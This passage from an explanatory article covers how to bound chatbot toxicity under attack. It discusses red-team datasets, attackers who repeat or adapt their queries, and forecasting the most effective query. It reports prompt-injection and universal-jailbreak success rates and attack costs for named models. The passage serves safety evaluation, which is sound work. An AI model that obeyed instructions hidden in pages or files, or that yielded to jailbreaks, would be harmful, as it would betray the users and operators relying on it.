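About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. One person's attacks tend to resemble each other, so this concentration matters if the company wants to generalise beyond the collection, even to other crowdworkers hired in the same way. It doesn't affect a bound for the collection itself. If those 50 people wrote about 620 attacks each, and the outcomes of two attacks by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the collection is about as informative as 1,500 attacks by different people.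 The DKW margin for a sample of that size is 0.032, compared with 0.006 for 38,961 independent attacks.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the data are incomplete. For example, the models had learned from computer code, but nobody in the dataset asked for harmful code. In their own informal tests, the researchers also found successful types of attack that the dataset does not contain.

The attacks also reflect the models the workers were talking to. Nearly half of the attacks, 17,739, targeted a single model whose only protection was a set of example conversations. Only about 7,900 targeted models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, as commercial chatbots are. None targeted the chatbot Zollo and colleagues tested.

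### Attackers who try again

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a query that fails once may work later. If a query has a 1% chance of drawing a toxic response on each independent try, the probability of at least one toxic response in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

A test that scores one response per query can miss the risk from repeated attempts. Suppose one chatbot gives a toxic response to any attack 1% of the time, while another always gives a toxic response to 1% of attacks and never to the rest. For both, 1% of single responses are toxic, so their toxicity quantiles can be identical. But if attackers try each attack 100 times, 63% of the attacks work at least once on the first chatbot and only 1% on the second.

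The company can still use a bound on single responses to limit how often persistent attackers succeed. If at most a share μ of single responses is toxic, then at most 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ of attacks succeed within k independent tries. The worst case is the first chatbot, where every attack has the same small chance of success on each try. To show that at most 5% of attacks succeed within 100 tries, the company must show that μ is at most about 0.05%. At 95% confidence, that takes about 5,840 single responses, none of them toxic.

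The company could instead take 59 attacks, generate 100 responses to each and record the worst score for each attack. If all 59 worst scores are clean, the company can make the same claim from 5,900 responses. The second chatbot, which easily meets the 5% requirement, would pass this test 55% of the time but would almost never pass the test with single responses. Scoring repeated responses is therefore better when a few attacks account for most of the risk.

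If the chatbot generates text without random sampling, as in the red-team experiment, resending a query produces the same response, so an attacker has to change the wording to get a different one.

NIST, the US standards agency, advised in January 2025 that testing attacks over several attempts may give more realistic results. In its experiments on AI agents, repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each try, one extra try would have raised the rate to 82%, so some attacks must have been much less likely to work than others.

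Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, count how many responses a model generates to each prompt, up to and including the first unsafe one. Their method predicts a lower bound on this number from the prompt's text, and the bound is meant to be correct for at least 90% of new prompts. A company could use such bounds to limit how often users may resend a prompt.

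The method first trains a model to predict how many responses a prompt will get before an unsafe one appears, then uses fresh prompts to check how often the prediction is too high. A safe prompt might need thousands of responses, so the researchers cannot keep running every prompt until one is unsafe. They select some prompts at random, giving those that need long runs a lower chance of selection, and generate a limited number of responses to each. To correct for the uneven selection, they use importance weights, equal to one over each prompt's probability of selection. They know these weights exactly because they set the probabilities themselves.

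The method was tested on 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using Llama 3.2 1B and about 30 million responses. A response counted as unsafe if its Detoxify score was above 0.5. The bounds were correct for close to 90% of test prompts at every sampling budget, and varied little over five runs. Predictions without the correction were too cautious, and a simpler way of allocating the responses gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

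The guarantee allows each response to depend on earlier ones. In principle, it therefore covers attackers who change their approach after a failure, provided that the calibration data come from attackers who do the same. The toxicity experiment, however, only repeated the same prompts. Davidov and colleagues warn that the 90% guarantee is an average over all prompts and may not hold within a group selected for its high or low bounds. Attackers who search for weak points select prompts in a similar way. The prompts must also be independent draws from one distribution, so the method still needs a representative sample.

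### Forecasting the most effective query

A chatbot in use also receives many more distinct attacks than any test includes. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 queries will be. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behaviour. This probability can be informative even if the query has not yet produced that behaviour.

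Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The researchers found that −ln Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n reduces it by about the same proportion. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln Q(n) has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Two more reductions of a quarter give forecasts of 0.56% for one query in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000. An attacker who found the one-in-100,000 query and sent it 100 times would have a nearly 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

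In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and tested them on four models. They forecast how likely the worst query was to produce one specific harmful sentence, so most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very far off. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution. In a smaller test that counted any response containing a key piece of information, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

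These forecasts have no confidence level. A bound that assumes nothing about the shape of the tail would need about 300,000 scored queries to cover all but one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues use a much smaller test and extrapolate from its ten highest probabilities. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

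### Attackers who respond to the chatbot

Because attackers adapt their queries to the chatbot, a collection made before release cannot reflect how people will attack the released version.

Most recent evidence concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent reads while carrying out a task. The success rates do not apply to toxicity, but the difference between fixed and revised attacks is relevant. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed attack for each task and then with up to 64 attempts that started from that attack and adapted to the agent. The last column gives the highest success rate that 64 independent repetitions of the fixed attacks could produce, calculated from the formula for repeated tries.

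| Model | Fixed attacks | Revised attacks | Most that repetition could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 27% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 85% |

Revising the attacks raised their success rate against GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 by far more than repeating them could have, but repetition alone could in theory explain the whole increase against Sonnet 5. GPT-5.5 resisted the fixed attacks best, yet revised attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5.

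*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found that adaptive attacks were far more successful than static ones, and suggests that safety training now blocks most well-documented static attacks. Ganguli and colleagues published their attack data partly to help others build safer models. A current model may therefore score well on that data because it was trained on similar attacks, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it would respond to new ones.

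In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. The rates do not estimate how often attacks succeed in practice, because a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results and participants knew more about their targets than real attackers usually would.

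The competition also showed that attacks can be specific to one model. The researchers released 95 attacks that worked against Qwen but against none of the closed models. A company that tested a closed model on those 95 would see none succeed, although other attacks from the same competition worked on it.

A failure to find successful attacks is hard to interpret. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports an adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the systems tested. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the search may have failed, and it limits its claims to fixed attacks.

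Official reviews reach similar conclusions about safeguards in general. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported, based on developers' own figures, that attackers given ten tries succeed at prompt injection about half the time, and that this rate had fallen slightly over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that attackers' success rate was still high and that worst-case robustness was improving slowly.

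The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. If someone shares such an attack after a company has certified its chatbot, the mix of attacks can change within days.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Some evaluators now measure how much time or money a successful attack takes. UK AISI found that the expert time needed for a universal jailbreak on biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two systems released six months apart. Protection was much weaker for some other systems and types of request. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that costs differed more than a hundredfold between four leading models. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol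 below an estimated $14,000.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a red team whose members choose their own attacks against the protected model. The developer plots how many harmful requests each member fulfils against the time they spend. Unlike scores on a fixed set of queries, the results reflect how attackers persist and adapt.

These measures do not require a specified distribution of attacks, but they depend on the testers' skill. Someone else may find an easier attack the next day, and the measures do not give the probability of that. They suit questions such as whether an amateur could get instructions for a weapon, where one success matters. A quantile is more useful for toxicity, where the company expects many attempts and wants to limit how many of them work.

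### What a bound on collected attacks still means

A company can make an accurate claim if it names the attack collection and its date. For example, it could state with 95% confidence that at least 95% of its chatbot's responses to a particular set of attacks collected in November 2026 score 0.05 or less. It should also name the model version, system prompt, sampling settings and scorer.

Such a bound is useful for comparing how different system prompts or versions of a chatbot handle the same attacks. The comparison does not show which would do better against people who adapt, as the results for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 illustrate. The company also needs to keep some attacks from its developers. If they fix the failures in a sample and then score the same sample again, the chatbot is no longer independent of the data, and the new bound is invalid.

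A claim about a higher quantile needs renewal sooner. Suppose the company has certified that 95% of responses to the old attacks score 0.05 or less, and that a share ν of current attacks is of new kinds that all succeed. If the rest still resemble the collection, the certified share falls to (1 − ν) × 95%. A claim that the median is at most 0.05 is no longer certified once new kinds exceed 47% of attacks. For the 92.5% quantile, the limit is 2.6%.

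The company can estimate ν after release by having people sort a random sample of recent attacks into familiar and new kinds. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter, but a company that certifies a high quantile may need to collect new attacks more often, especially after changing its chatbot. Renewing the certificate by direct scoring takes only a few hundred responses each time, so most of the effort goes into finding skilled people to attack the current version.
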